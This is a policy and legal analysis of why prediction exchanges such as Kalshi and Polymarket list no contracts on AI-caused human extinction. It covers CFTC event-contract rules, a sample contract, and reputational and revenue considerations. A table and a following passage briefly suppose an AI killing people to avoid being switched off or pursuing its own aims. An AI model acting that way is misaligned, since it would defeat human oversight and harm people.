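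Before 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for every new futures contract. The exchange had to show that trading in the contract would not be "contrary to the public interest", according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. The CFTC took this to mean, among other things, that a contract needed an economic purpose, such as helping businesses hedge a risk. The test was not very demanding. The agency approved futures on barge freight rates, catastrophe insurance and the temperature in Atlanta, and it never prohibited a futures contract for lacking an economic purpose.

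Congress abolished the requirement in 2000 and introduced self-certification. An exchange now files its declaration at least one business day before trading begins. In 2010, Congress restored some control in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Act contains the Special Rule, which allows the CFTC to bar an event contract if:

- the contract involves activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, and
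- the CFTC determines that the contract is contrary to the public interest.

The five subjects in the first condition are called the enumerated activities. The CFTC can add "other similar activity" to the list by regulation, but as of June 2026 it had never done so. It could try to add mass death or human extinction, though it would have to explain how an outcome like extinction is similar to activities like war and gaming.

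Congress's only recorded discussion of the provision is a short conversation between Lincoln and Senator Dianne Feinstein. Lincoln was mostly concerned with gambling, and gave the Super Bowl and the Kentucky Derby as examples of events people might bet on. The two senators also said the provision would let the CFTC block trading on terrorism and war. The CFTC gives the conversation little weight because courts regard remarks by individual legislators as poor evidence of what Congress intended.

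Lincoln has since described the purpose more narrowly. In a letter to the CFTC in April 2026, the former senator wrote that the agency should prohibit contracts that refer directly to specific acts of terrorism, the assassination of named people and military operations, but allow those that help people manage "real economic exposure". An extinction contract fits neither description. It doesn't refer to a specific attack, and it is a poor way to manage risk because the payout would come when money had no use.

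### Rule 40.11 and the election cases

The CFTC adopted Rule 40.11 in 2011 to implement the Special Rule. Its wording was stricter than the statute's. The statute covered contracts that "involve" an enumerated activity, while the regulation covered any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one. The regulation also barred exchanges from listing such contracts, without mentioning a public-interest finding. A separate paragraph allowed the CFTC to review a doubtful contract for 90 days and required it to ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review. The agency didn't define any of the five activities.

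The CFTC first used the Special Rule against the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex), which had certified 14 contracts on the 2012 elections. The agency reasoned that the contracts involved gaming because trading them resembled betting on an election. It found them contrary to the public interest because the economic effects of an election are too unpredictable for anyone to use the contracts as a hedge. It also thought they might damage the integrity of elections.

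The CFTC's 2023 order against Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress relied on similar arguments. The CFTC defined gambling to include staking something of value on a game, a contest or a "contingent event". Taken literally, "contingent event" covers every event contract, including one on extinction, although the CFTC's case against Kalshi rested on elections being contests. The CFTC also argued that the contracts involved unlawful activity, since many states prohibit betting on elections.

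In September 2024, Judge Jia Cobb ruled that Kalshi's contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The court didn't consider whether they were contrary to the public interest. The ruling weakened the simplest legal argument against an extinction contract, that trading in it is itself gambling.

As of June 2026, these were the only two cases in which the CFTC had applied the Special Rule to prohibit contracts. The number probably understates the rule's effect, because an exchange can withdraw a contract before the agency decides. In December 2020, another exchange, ErisX, filed contracts on National Football League games, and the CFTC opened a review. ErisX withdrew them in March 2021, a day before the review deadline. A commissioner later disclosed that CFTC staff had drafted an order prohibiting them. An exchange could also withdraw an extinction contract, or decide not to file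 it.

### From an automatic ban to a case-by-case test

*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes a 2024 CFTC proposal that would have treated every contract involving an enumerated activity as contrary to the public interest. The CFTC withdrew it in February 2026, after the change of administration. Markets Media's *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal* (2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation", meaning regulation in which officials judge whether a product is worth having instead of leaving the choice to buyers.

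The agency then asked for public comments, received about 3,500, and published a replacement on 12 June. Under this proposal, the CFTC can bar a contract only if it finds that the contract is an event contract, involves an enumerated activity, and is contrary to the public interest. Lofchie explains in *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* that the test for whether a contract involves an activity is whether its settlement depends on something that happens within that activity.

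The final rule, approved on 4 December, keeps this test. According to Gayed, a contract involves an enumerated activity only when the settlement depends on an occurrence in that activity, its extent, or a contingency within it. A contract that is merely about a related subject does not qualify. The rule also keeps case-by-case review and imposes no automatic ban.

The CFTC treats contracts on war, terrorism and assassination more harshly than contracts on sport. It expects to find that contracts settling directly on any of these three are contrary to the public interest "in the overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

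| Text | Contracts it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Special Rule (2010) | Those that "involve" an enumerated activity | The CFTC may bar a contract if it finds it contrary to the public interest |
| Rule 40.11 (2011) | Those that involve, relate to or reference one | Exchanges "shall not list" them, and the CFTC may open a 90-day review |
| Proposal of 2024, withdrawn in 2026 | Those that involve one | Automatic ban |
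| Final rule (December 2026) | Those whose settlement depends on an occurrence in one | The CFTC weighs several factors and may bar the contract by order |

The final rule has not yet taken effect, so the broader and vaguer 2011 wording is still in force in early December 2026, as it has been for as long as Kalshi has been open. The new test shows what an exchange could list from 2027, but any exchange that avoided the subject in the past did so under the 2011 wording.

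### Taking a sample contract through the test

Suppose Kalshi considers a contract that pays $1 to holders of YES shares if artificial intelligence causes human extinction by 31 December 2030, and otherwise pays $1 to holders of NO shares.

A contract on AI-caused extinction would almost certainly count as an event contract. The Commodity Exchange Act requires the underlying event to have a financial, commercial or economic consequence, and extinction would end all commerce. The event must also be beyond the traders' control, and almost no trader controls whether AI causes extinction. If an exchange wanted to exclude employees of the leading AI companies, it could do so in its rules.

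Whether the contract involves an enumerated activity is less clear. The sample terms don't mention war, terrorism or crime. On a narrow reading, the contract involves no enumerated activity, because settlement depends only on whether AI has wiped out humanity, not on how. On a wider reading, the contract involves war if an act of war could trigger the payment. A cautious exchange would prepare for the wider reading, because AI could cause extinction in several ways that resemble enumerated activities.

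The June proposal defines these activities broadly. Traders Union's *CFTC proposes Rule 40.11 overhaul for prediction markets oversight* reports that war includes belligerent military activity without a formal declaration, that terrorism includes cyberattacks, and that assassination includes any intentional killing of an individual. The table applies these definitions to some ways AI might cause extinction.

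| How AI causes extinction | Enumerated activity it might fall under |
|---|---|
| Two countries' AI-controlled weapons escalate a conflict | War |
| A terrorist group uses AI to design and release a deadly virus | Terrorism and unlawful activity |
| An AI shuts down power and water supplies through cyberattacks | Terrorism, if the attacker can be a machine |
| An AI deliberately kills people to prevent them from switching it off | Assassination, if an AI can kill intentionally |
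| A company releases a dangerous system in breach of a safety law | Unlawful activity |
| A system that its owners run lawfully destroys the food supply by accident | None |

Several of these classifications may not fit an AI acting on its own. Lawyers usually understand murder and terrorism as crimes committed by people, so it is unclear whether the AI would be doing something "unlawful". Polymarket's contract on whether a US authority will charge an AI with a crime involves much the same uncertainty. Even if an AI can't commit a crime, the company that built it may have committed one through recklessness.

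### What the exclusions would do

An exchange could try to avoid the Special Rule by adding this sentence to the contract: "This contract does not pay holders of YES shares if the extinction results from war, terrorism, assassination or any violation of federal or state law." No act of war could then trigger the payment, even on the wider reading.

The added sentence would change what the contract measures. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction by the deadline, with 8 percentage points from the first five causes in the table and 2 from an accident with a lawful system. The revised contract covers only those last 2 points. Leaving aside the payment problem, it would be worth 2 cents to this trader, who thinks the chance of AI-caused extinction is five times as high. Newspapers would probably still report a 2-cent price as a 2% chance of extinction.

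The sentence would also exclude the scenarios that people worried about AI discuss most, in which a system pursues its own aims and deliberately kills the people in its way. To keep these scenarios in the contract, the exchange would have to argue that a machine killing billions of people isn't an intentional killing. Without them, the contract wouldn't cover what most buyers thought they were betting on.

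Revising the contract would also complicate settlement. The original requires someone to establish that AI caused the extinction. The revised version also requires someone to decide whether the cause was an act of war, an attack, a crime or an accident. Investigators can take years to answer such questions about an ordinary disaster, even with witnesses and courts to help them.

Exclusions work better when an event's possible causes are easy to separate. A contract on the death of a head of state, for example, could exclude killings, and a doctor or coroner could normally tell whether the exclusion applied. An AI-caused extinction might involve a cyberattack, a military response and an industrial accident in one chain of events, and it would be hard to say which of them had caused the extinction.

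An extinction caused by an asteroid involves no enumerated activity on any reading of the Special Rule, so a contract on it would need no exclusions. Astronomers might also be able to predict the impact well in advance. If the rule were the main reason exchanges list no AI extinction contracts, Kalshi would have no legal reason to avoid the asteroid version. Yet neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to list an extinction contract of any kind.

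### The public-interest factors

If the CFTC decides that a contract involves an enumerated activity, it has to judge whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. EconoTimes reports that under the final rule the agency will weigh these factors together: the contract's usefulness for hedging and price discovery, weaknesses in settlement, the risk of manipulation, the possible misuse of confidential information, and the strain on the exchange's compliance systems.

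The sample contract would do badly on most of them. Nobody can use it to insure against extinction itself. A trader might buy YES shares and sell them before the deadline to profit from growing public fear of AI, but shares in AI companies or a fund that tracks them are probably a better hedge against the financial effects of that fear. Its value for price discovery is also doubtful, since its price would depend heavily on interest rates and traders' need for cash.

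Trading on confidential information could be a serious problem. Employees of an AI company would hear about a dangerous incident before the public did. They could buy YES shares at 3 cents and sell them at 6 cents after the news came out, doubling their money even though no extinction had occurred. AI companies already have trouble stopping employees from betting on model release dates.

Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets*, a law firm's summary of the June proposal, says the agency seemed receptive to broad, objectively measurable outcomes. Its examples are whether France will play in the World Cup final and which film will win the Academy Award for Best Picture. Human extinction is a broad outcome and would be plain enough if it happened. AI's role is the one part of the sample contract that nobody can measure objectively.

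These factors matter only for contracts that involve an enumerated activity. If the CFTC accepts that the sample contract doesn't involve one, it can't use the Special Rule to bar the contract, even if officials think it is tasteless or useless.

### What would happen after listing

Kalshi could certify the extinction contract on a Monday and open trading on Tuesday. Under the final rule, the agency must begin any review within 10 days of the listing. The remaining steps, as EconoTimes sets them out, are:

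- by day 15, the CFTC gives the exchange its concerns in writing
- by day 30, the exchange may reply, and may offer changes or safeguards
- by day 60, the agency's Director of Market Oversight may make a recommendation
- by day 70, the exchange may respond to the recommendation
- by day 90, the commission may issue a final order.

If the CFTC issues no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay on the exchange. The agency can extend the review only if the exchange requests or agrees to an extension.

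The exchange may also be able to keep the contract trading during the review. The CFTC acknowledged in its June proposal that it can ask an exchange to suspend a contract, but that nothing in the Act requires the exchange to agree. It accepted that people would therefore sometimes trade contracts the agency later prohibited, and said the exchange would then have to close their positions. KPMG (2026) noted the same possibility in a summary of the proposal for clients.

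An exchange that wanted publicity could therefore offer an extinction contract for around three months, even if it expected to lose. It would risk legal costs, a public dispute with its regulator, and the work of closing customers' positions. These are good reasons to skip a contract that may bring in little revenue, but they don't amount to a legal prohibition. Kalshi accepted a lawsuit lasting more than a year for a contract it valued more.

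### Duties that apply to every contract

In addition to the Special Rule, a regulated exchange must meet requirements that apply equally to every contract, whether it concerns extinction by AI or by asteroid. The exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It must also enforce each contract's terms and watch for trading that distorts prices or disrupts settlement.

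When an exchange certifies a contract, it takes responsibility for meeting these duties. If the CFTC's staff doubt the certification, the agency can open proceedings for false certification and suspend the contract until the proceedings end. This suspension doesn't require the exchange's consent, unlike one requested under the Special Rule. The agency can also take the exchange to court.

An older case shows what the CFTC looks for. In June 2010, it approved contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. It found the contracts hard to manipulate because an independent company would collect the figures and had an incentive to keep them accurate. The exchange also banned trading by studio employees who compiled the figures.

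The sample extinction contract has no such source for a YES result. A strict regulator could say that an exchange can't promise to enforce the contract's terms if nobody would be alive to apply them.

An exchange could reasonably reply that the NO side of an extinction contract would always be easy to settle correctly, because everyone would know on the last day that humanity still existed. It is also hard to imagine anyone faking extinction, or causing it in order to profit from a YES share. In this respect, an extinction contract is safer than Kalshi's contract on who would be a bridesmaid at Taylor Swift's wedding, since the bride could decide the result and dozens of people might know it in advance. If Kalshi could certify the bridesmaid contract, it could probably find a way to certify one on extinction.

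An extinction contract's price would be easier to manipulate than its outcome, as was true of Polymarket's contract on the Second Coming. An exchange could reduce this risk by refusing to list a second contract that depends on that price, but it couldn't stop someone from buying YES shares to create an alarming headline.

The CFTC may be getting stricter about certification. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that the CFTC was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified the agency of proposed contracts. Kalshi said the agency had flagged submissions about the weather. If even weather contracts can lead to an inquiry, a company's lawyers might prefer not to test the rules with a contract on human extinction.

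### The case for a stricter reading

Critics of the CFTC think the law already requires it to keep more contracts off exchanges. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses "industry-friendly regulators" of misapplying the Commodity Exchange Act and burdening themselves with procedure. Beylin, quoted in DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps*, calls the agency's interpretation "pretty good" but "far from the only defensible reading", and says it serves partly to excuse the CFTC for not having enforced Rule 40.11 since allowing contracts on NFL games.

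The best evidence for a stricter reading is the CFTC's statement, when it adopted Rule 40.11 in 2011, that it had "determined to prohibit contracts based upon the activities enumerated" by Congress. The Special Rule requires a determination that contracts are contrary to the public interest, and this statement can be read as making that determination for all five activities at once. On this reading, an exchange breaks the law by listing a contract on war, and the CFTC doesn't need to review the contract.

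The CFTC replies that Congress said it "may" make such a determination, which leaves it free to decide either way about a particular contract. It also points out that Rule 40.11 provides for a review of contracts that "may involve" an enumerated activity, and that it made specific findings against both Nadex and Kalshi. The reply is persuasive about how the agency has behaved but less so about what the statute requires, because an agency with discretion can often use it to set a general rule, as the CFTC proposed to do in 2024.

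For an extinction contract, the wording of the 2011 rule matters more than this dispute. The sample contract doesn't "reference" war or terrorism, but it could "relate to" them, since AI might cause extinction through either. The exclusions that help under the new test could hurt under the old one, because a sentence that excludes extinction through war refers to war, and a regulator who reads the rule literally could hold that against the contract. Until the new rule takes effect, an exchange can't be sure that either draft is lawful.

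Even on the strictest reading, the law doesn't ban contracts about death. A ban would require the CFTC to add to the list of activities or Congress to change the law. Congress has singled out particular markets before. The Act's definition of a commodity covers practically everything except onions and box-office receipts. Congress added the box-office exception a month after the CFTC approved the film contracts, so they never traded.

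KPMG mentioned the "potential for federal legislation" on prediction markets in August 2026. Much of the political pressure comes from sports contracts, which brought in about $6 billion of trading in December 2025 alone, according to Gayed. Many state gambling authorities have tried to regulate them. A law written in response might not affect catastrophe contracts, or it might restrict them along with everything else.

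### Exchanges outside the licensing system

Two small American markets, the Iowa Electronic Markets at the University of Iowa and the non-profit site PredictIt, operate without a licence under letters in which CFTC staff say they won't recommend enforcement action. PredictIt's letter limits it to economic indicators and to elections and other significant political questions "not involving war, terrorism, or assassination". An extinction contract would be hard to fit within those limits, so US regulation probably explains why PredictIt doesn't list one. But PredictIt is far too small to explain the absence of these contracts elsewhere.

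Polymarket's international site, which is outside the CFTC's review process, is a more important case. It offers war contracts, such as bets on whether Russia will capture a particular town, that the CFTC would expect to prohibit in almost every case on a licensed exchange. An extinction contract involves war only indirectly, if at all, so it would be inconsistent for the company to offer those bets but avoid an extinction contract because of the Special Rule.

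American law could still influence Polymarket's international site indirectly. The company depends on the CFTC's goodwill to expand its American exchange, and KPMG expects that later rules may cover prediction markets that run on blockchains, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies. Managers might therefore avoid contracts there that would embarrass them in Washington. That would be a business decision, though, and the same managers have kept the war contracts.

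## The view that exchanges decline such contracts to protect reputation and revenue

An extinction contract might be bad business for an exchange. It would probably earn little, and newspapers and senators could accuse the exchange of letting people profit from the end of the world. They might then turn against the contracts that bring in most of its money.

This explanation is an inference from how exchanges, and an earlier government project, responded when people objected to betting on death. The companies' statements quoted below are about assassinations, wars and the deaths of political leaders, and none mentions AI or extinction.

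### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2001 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding work on prediction markets. One project was the Policy Analysis Market, which a small company called Net Exchange designed with several academics, including Robin Hanson.

Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* describes a planned market covering eight countries in the Middle East. Traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth every quarter, along with American military activity and financial involvement there. Other contracts would cover US economic output, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. The designers most wanted people to bet on combinations of events, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect the country's stability, and how that would affect oil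 prices.

The stakes were small because the team had budgeted $50,000 to subsidise trading, which limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. It planned to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, who would get $100 each, and to open trading to the public in January 2004.

On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project. According to *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003), the market's website was to offer contracts on the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the King of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack. Wyden called the project "morally questionable" and "dubiously useful".

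Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks. He says the Arafat and North Korea examples were colourful illustrations of miscellaneous contracts, shown in the faint background of a sample screen. This is only a partial defence, because the team did plan to offer some miscellaneous contracts and had not yet chosen them.

*Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) recounts that the next day's newspapers called the market "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque". The Pentagon cancelled it before the day was over. Hanson says nobody from Congress asked before the cancellation whether the accusations were true, or whether the team could drop the offending contracts. John Poindexter, who headed the office that ran the programme, resigned soon afterwards.

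Public disgust ended the project, which might have lost its funding anyway. The Senate had already voted to cut off all funding for Poindexter's office because of privacy concerns about another of its programmes, Total Information Awareness. Wyden's press release presents the project's cancellation as a step towards closing that programme too.

Hanson later studied the press coverage in a working paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, which the economics blog Econlib (2005) summarises. Independent raters scored 396 pieces of coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable. Hanson then compared the scores with six signs that a journalist was well informed:

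- the piece mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge
- it appeared longer after the controversy broke out
- it was longer
- it was written as news rather than opinion
- it appeared in a more prestigious publication
- it appeared in a publication that came out less often.

All six signs of knowledge were associated with more favourable coverage. Hanson concluded that informed journalists tended to like the project and that the government had followed uninformed opinion. However, Hanson had helped design the market, and some of the six signs are only rough measures of knowledge. One of the blog's readers suggested that later articles were more favourable because people take time to think up a rationale for a bad idea.

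For an exchange, the timing of press coverage matters more than who was right. The hostile articles came first, and the Pentagon gave up within a day. A company that listed an extinction contract might eventually get thoughtful coverage from magazines, but its managers would first have to withstand the hostile coverage.

### Contracts on President Trump leaving office

Over the Labor Day weekend of 2025, rumours spread online that President Trump had died, after he had not appeared in public for several days. White, in *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president's demise*, describes how people first bet on the rumour indirectly, through a Kalshi contract on whether JD Vance would stop being vice president that year, which would happen if he became president. The contract's price rose from around 6 cents to more than 15.

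Both exchanges then opened contracts on whether Trump would be "out as President" by the end of the year. These had attracted $1.5 million in total when White wrote about them. Polymarket's contract would pay the YES side if Trump died, while Kalshi's would pay both sides according to the last price before his death.

White thought the contracts came "alarmingly close to assassination markets", in which a killer could profit by betting on the victim's death. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, advises both companies, though Kalshi said he did not help choose its contracts.

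Roberts (2025), in *Investors are betting big on 'prediction markets' Kalshi and Polymarket*, thought the accusations might be overblown but noted public unease about bets on war and politicians' health. The contracts seem to have stayed listed despite the criticism, since Roberts was still describing their terms at the end of September.

Kalshi applied its exception for death inconsistently. White found the exception in a contract on Lisa Cook leaving the board of the Federal Reserve, but not in a contract on the departure of its chair, Jerome Powell. The company may have been deciding case by case at that stage.

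### The Khamenei contract

Kalshi's exception mattered much more in February 2026, when the exchange had a contract on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, would be out of office before 1 March. American warships had gathered near Iran, and Kalshi promoted the contract on social media for days. On 28 February, US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei.

Many YES holders expected $1 per share, but Kalshi paused trading and settled the contract at the last price before the death. If that price was 40 cents, a YES share would pay 40 cents instead of $1, and a NO share would pay 60 cents instead of nothing. Someone who bought YES at 30 cents would make 10 cents instead of 70, and someone who bought at 90 cents as the news spread would lose 50.

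Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote on X, "We don't list markets directly tied to death," as quoted in Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026). He added that where death was one possible outcome, Kalshi wrote its rules to stop people from profiting from it. *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* quotes more of the statement, in which Mansour says Kalshi offered the Khamenei contract because a change of leadership in Iran has major effects.

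Traders were furious, and one wrote on Kalshi's Discord forum that it was "wild" to lose out on "a 100% correct prediction" because of the fine print. Kalshi refunded all fees and reimbursed net losses. Mansour said nobody had lost money, but some traders posted receipts that they said showed losses.

The following Thursday, customers filed a class action in a federal court in California. They argued that death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office, and that Kalshi knew this, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. The *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026) calls the exception a "fine-print mechanism" for avoiding payment.

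Michigan Public puts trading in the contract at more than $54 million. Breen, in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, gives $21.7 million, perhaps because the larger figure includes other deadlines. The contract was popular by either figure, but after the refunds Kalshi earned no fees from it and had to pay some customers' losses.

Mansour also said that US exchanges may not offer a contract that settles directly on someone's death. His claim is broader than the Special Rule, which lists assassination and war but not death in general. Other exchanges evidently thought they had more freedom. Breen reports that Gemini, which is also CFTC-regulated, listed contracts on whether Khamenei would remain Supreme Leader through various dates, and settled them as NO after he was killed. PredictIt listed a contract on Khamenei leaving office by 1 May, and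 paid the YES side.

Kalshi had a legal reason to be careful because this death was an assassination. But its exception also covers a leader's death from natural causes, which the Special Rule does not. The company seems to have chosen a wider safety margin than its competitors did. Fear of the headline "Kalshi pays out on death" could explain that choice, as could fear of the CFTC.

### The nuclear detonation contract

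Polymarket faced a similar controversy a few days later over the nuclear contract it erased from its site. The contract, "Nuclear weapon detonation by...?", had deadlines at the end of March, June and December. It was up for only a few hours on 3 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports at least $650,000 in trading.

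HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that an earlier Polymarket contract on a nuclear detonation in 2025 drew more than $1.7 million in bets and a 2023 version drew almost $700,000. The news page *Everything is gambling now* suggests that nuclear war in 2026 "might be just a bit too real".

HODL FM also reports that Polymarket had just advertised the contract on X, in a post that put the chance of a detonation before the end of the year at 22%. The post drew immediate criticism, and the company deleted it. Polymarket issued no formal statement about removing the contract.

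This is the best evidence for the commercial view. The company and the question were the same in 2025 and 2026, and winners could have spent their money after most nuclear detonations. The contract seems to have been on the international site, outside the CFTC's listing rules. The main changes between the two years were a war in the Middle East and far more public attention.

Critics objected to the bad taste of such contracts, but The Block reports that they also warned that people with secret military information could profit. The concern was topical because an account called "Magamyman" had just made more than $553,000 from well-timed bets on Iran and Khamenei. Polymarket may have worried about an insider trading investigation as much as about its image. That worry applies only partly to an extinction contract, since nobody is likely to have inside knowledge of when humanity will end.

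### The exchanges' rules on death

On 2 March, two days after Khamenei's death, Kalshi filed a new rule, Rule 6.3(e), with the CFTC. PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* explains the rule, which took effect on 17 March. If the person at the centre of a contract dies, the contract settles by default at the last traded price before the death. If the events leading to the death had already affected trading, Kalshi can use an earlier price. If no past price is fair, a Kalshi committee sets the price. Kalshi can also halt trading when it reasonably believes a death is imminent, and traders cannot appeal against its decisions.

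Kalshi told the CFTC that the rule would reduce "perverse incentives", but it does so only partly, because someone who buys YES shares early can still sell them at a profit if other traders come to expect a death.

Rule 6.3(e), read literally, wouldn't apply to an extinction contract, because it covers contracts about "a natural person" and an extinction contract is about everyone. But Mansour's broader statement that Kalshi doesn't list markets "directly tied to death" seems to rule one out.

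Kalshi could not use its normal compromise, an exception for death, in an extinction contract. It could list the Khamenei contract with that exception because the Supreme Leader might have resigned or lost power in some other way. Every YES result in an extinction contract involves death, so the exception would leave nothing to bet on.

Kalshi has also advertised its policy. In March 2026 it put up billboards around Washington and bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post*. One of the campaign's messages was that Kalshi doesn't offer death markets, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Campaign Calls Out Key Misconceptions Emanating from Congress*. Having told lawmakers this, the company would find it embarrassing to open a market on human extinction.

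Polymarket's position is harder to establish. Polymarket US's customer guidance page, *Market Integrity*, covers insider trading, fraud and manipulation but doesn't mention death or violence. The standards, which Polymarket announced for both of its sites, prohibit trading by anyone with enough authority or influence to affect an event. On an extinction contract, that might exclude the heads of AI companies.

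On the international site, Polymarket's contracts on Trump and Khamenei had no exception for death. Traders in the Khamenei contract disagreed about timing, specifically whether news reports on 28 February amounted to "a consensus of credible reporting" before the deadline. Kalshi's announced policy would be enough to explain why it lists no extinction contract, but Polymarket doesn't appear to follow a similar policy.

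### What an extinction contract would earn

Roberts reported in September 2025 that Kalshi charged around 1% on bets and that customers were betting an average of $19 million a day, which comes to about $190,000 a day in fees. Polymarket charged no fees at the time.

Most of the betting on Kalshi was on sport. The newsletter post *Yes, Kalshi Is Still Marketing Itself As A Betting Platform* put sport at 50% to 80% of weekly trading before the 2025 football season. Customers who sued Kalshi later that year alleged that betting totalled about $2 billion in September and that sport made up 90% of that month's volume, according to Front Office Sports. The two estimates are broadly consistent, although the plaintiffs had a motive to choose a striking month and September is early in the football season.

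The table applies a 1% fee to several contracts for comparison. It includes Polymarket's to show what they would have earned at Kalshi's rate.

| Contract | Exchange | Trading volume | Fees at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| College basketball tournament, 2025 | Kalshi | $504.2 million | $5.04 million |
| NBA Finals, 2025 | Kalshi | $130.5 million | $1.31 million |
| Federal Reserve rate decision, September 2025 | Kalshi | $88.5 million | $885,000 |
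| Khamenei out of office | Kalshi | $54 million | $540,000, before refunds |
| Nuclear detonation, 2026 | Polymarket | $838,000 | $8,380 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027, by June 2026 | Polymarket | $78,000 | $780 |

If an extinction contract attracted as much trading as the nuclear contract did before its removal, it would bring in about as much as Kalshi earned in an average hour in 2025.

Long contracts such as those on extinction also earn the exchange fees slowly, because they tie up money that customers could otherwise bet repeatedly. A customer who puts $1 into a four-year contract and waits for the result pays about 1 cent in fees, while one who bets $1 on sport every week for four years makes 208 bets and pays about $2.08.

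Low revenue alone doesn't explain why exchanges list no contracts on AI-caused extinction, because they list many other tiny contracts. A strange contract can also become popular. Even excluding trading driven by the accidental reward, a 1% fee on Polymarket's contract on the return of Jesus Christ would have brought in about $400,000.

Grim contracts can also serve as advertising. Kalshi promoted its Khamenei contract and Polymarket promoted the odds of a nuclear detonation, presumably to attract new customers. Many people would click on a post giving the odds that AI kills everyone. An exchange might list such a contract for the attention, even if it earned very little in fees, unless it expected the attention to do more harm than good.

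### What the exchanges could lose

The harm could be severe because Kalshi's sports business is already being challenged in court. Schoenbaum (2026) reports in *Federal judge lets Utah enforce its anti-gambling laws on the prediction market* that courts in Maryland, Nevada, Ohio, New York and Wisconsin had also ruled against Kalshi, while judges in New Jersey, Tennessee, Arizona and Minnesota had sided with it. Utah's law bans bets on events within a game, such as which player scores first, and these bets are an important source of revenue for the leading exchanges.

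Kalshi therefore needs support in Congress and at the CFTC. By a rough calculation, a small contract would justify very little political risk. If every month were like the one in the customers' lawsuit, $2 billion in monthly bets would earn Kalshi about $240 million a year in fees. An extinction contract that earned $10,000 would lose money on average if listing it raised the chance of losing a year of those fees by more than 1 in 24,000.

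Both exchanges respond to political pressure. On 23 March 2026, two senators announced legislation that could severely restrict the industry, and Kalshi and Polymarket introduced new safeguards the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Kalshi barred political candidates from trading on their own campaigns and athletes from trading on their own sports. Polymarket tightened its rules on confidential information. These changes restricted who could trade, but neither company dropped a whole subject.

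Polymarket tightened its insider trading rules days after signing an exclusive partnership with Major League Baseball, according to yyctrader in *Polymarket Tightens Insider Trading Rules*. A sports league has obvious reasons to care about insider trading, and it might also dislike seeing its name beside odds on human extinction.

Other partners could have similar objections. CNN and CNBC use Kalshi's data in their coverage, and Robinhood, a stockbroking app, offers its customers some of Kalshi's contracts. A news channel might not want to display a daily probability of extinction, particularly one that depends heavily on interest rates, and a broker might not want customers to see the contract beside their retirement savings. Roberts adds that both exchanges were signing partnerships with AI companies, which might not welcome odds on whether their products will cause human extinction. These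 are guesses about what partners would think, and the partnerships may equally have had no influence.

Competitors would probably exploit the embarrassment of an exchange that listed an extinction contract. Bloomberg Government's *'Death Markets' and Attack Ads* (2026) quotes Benjamin Freeman, a Kalshi employee, who wrote that Polymarket's "irresponsible, dangerous, and illegal behavior" threatened legal American prediction markets. If Polymarket listed such a contract, Kalshi could use it in its next advertisements.

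### Grim contracts that stayed up

Exchanges have tolerated a great deal of bad publicity, which counts against this explanation. On Polymarket alone, people traded about half a billion dollars on when the United States would bomb Iran. Senator Chris Murphy said it was "insane this is legal" and promised a bill to outlaw it. Yet 404 Media's *Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy Has No Bottom* found that after Khamenei's death, a contract on the fall of the Iranian regime, with more than $5 million in bets, was at the top of Polymarket's front page.

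Removing the nuclear contract did not lead to a wider clean-up. More than a week later, beSpacific's *Polymarket hosts a future hellscape* (2026) republished a list of contracts still on Polymarket. One was on who would lead Iran at the end of 2026, with the new Supreme Leader among the possible answers, and another was on whether the regime would survive American strikes.

Polymarket had also resisted criticism in January 2025, when it offered contracts on the fires around Los Angeles. Critics called these "arson markets", because someone could start a fire to win a bet. According to White, the company has defended its controversial contracts as a source of answers for people directly affected by events, and has pointed out that it took no fees on them.

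Popularity may partly explain the difference. The contracts on American strikes had about 600 times as much trading as the nuclear contract, so removing them would have driven away far more of Polymarket's customers. An exchange is most likely to remove a contract that is shocking and little traded, and an extinction contract would probably be both at first. But the 2025 nuclear contract was also shocking and fairly small, and Polymarket offered the subject again in 2026, which suggests that the earlier version hadn't done the company much harm.

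Those earlier nuclear contracts also count against the commercial view. Polymarket listed a nuclear detonation in 2023 and again in 2025, so its managers were probably not too squeamish to list human extinction. The controversies of 2026 could make an exchange more cautious now, but they can't explain why it offered no extinction contract before then.

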